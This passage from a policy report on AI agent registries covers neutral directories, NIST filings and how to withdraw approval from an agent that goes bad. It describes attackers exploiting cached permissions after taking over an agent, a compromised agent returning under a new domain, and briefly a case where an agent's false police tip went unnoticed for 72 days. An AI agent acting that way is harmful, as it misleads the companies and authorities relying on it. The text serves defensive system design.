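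The operator of an open directory must also remove spam and fraud, and can abuse that power too. The practical difference between directories is whether a rejected publisher can learn why, appeal, and offer its agent elsewhere. Pautsch and colleagues suggest public logs of decisions to admit or remove agents, and community boards to settle disputes. They would reserve fuller vetting for agents that could do the most harm.

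The most developed proposals for a neutral directory, such as DNS-AID, build on the Domain Name System, which no single agent platform owns. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law wants governments to fund free tools for publishing and finding agents, and to expect platforms to support at least one open discovery standard. GoDaddy backs another domain-based system, the Agent Name Service, in comments summarised in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). GoDaddy sells domain names, so it would gain from either system.

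Domain names would stop a platform from making an agent unreachable, but they wouldn't make the agent easy to find. To find it, A would still need a service that can answer "who classifies industrial valves?", and that service would rank the answers. A neutral naming system would at least let several search services cover the same agents and compete, and a company could build its reviewed list from more than one service.

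### Withdrawing approval

If X changes for the worse after its review, or an attacker takes it over, the company has to remove it quickly.

Removing X from the registry doesn't necessarily stop A from calling it. Suppose the company's private copy of the registry updates once a day, A's software caches search results for an hour, and each token lasts an hour. In the worst case, A keeps sending X work for 25 hours after the removal, and X can use the last token for another hour. At 30 tasks an hour, X would receive 750 tasks in that time.

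The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe how an attacker can exploit this kind of delay. In their example, a support system checks an outside scheduling component's permissions only when it starts, so if an attacker later takes over the component, the system still relies on the old decision. The agencies recommend checking identity and permission at every request through one central service. That would reduce the delay to seconds in this example, but if the central service failed, the company would have to either stop all calls or let them through unchecked.

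Many of the companies and groups that commented to NIST want to cancel an agent's identity at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute. Booth and colleagues list an existing standard, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, as a possible way to create, update and revoke agents' identities across several systems. Without a standard like this, an administrator might remove X from the registry but forget its account in the shipping system.

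Pautsch and colleagues propose giving each registry entry a state, such as active, deprecated or revoked, with a date and a reason. Searches would leave out revoked agents, and every copy of the registry would have to pick up a change within a fixed time. They leave open who should have the authority to revoke an agent.

Hasty removal can also do damage. When someone removed left-pad, a tiny package, from npm, thousands of projects that depended on it broke. If X handled customs work for 5,000 companies, mistakenly removing it from a shared registry would hold up shipments at all of them. A company can protect itself by approving a second customs agent in advance. It could also let any security employee suspend an agent immediately but require a new review before reinstating it, since a mistaken suspension is usually easier to undo than a stolen payment.

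Fast removal helps only after someone has noticed a problem. A delay of 26 hours matters little compared with the 72 days Anthropic took to discover the false police tip. Regular tests of old declarations would probably do more than a faster cancellation system to shorten the time X stays in the registry after going bad.

With open discovery, there is no approval to withdraw. The company can block X's domain, but X can return under a new name, just as it could to escape a bad reputation. A list of permitted agents doesn't have this weakness, because the new name won't be on it.
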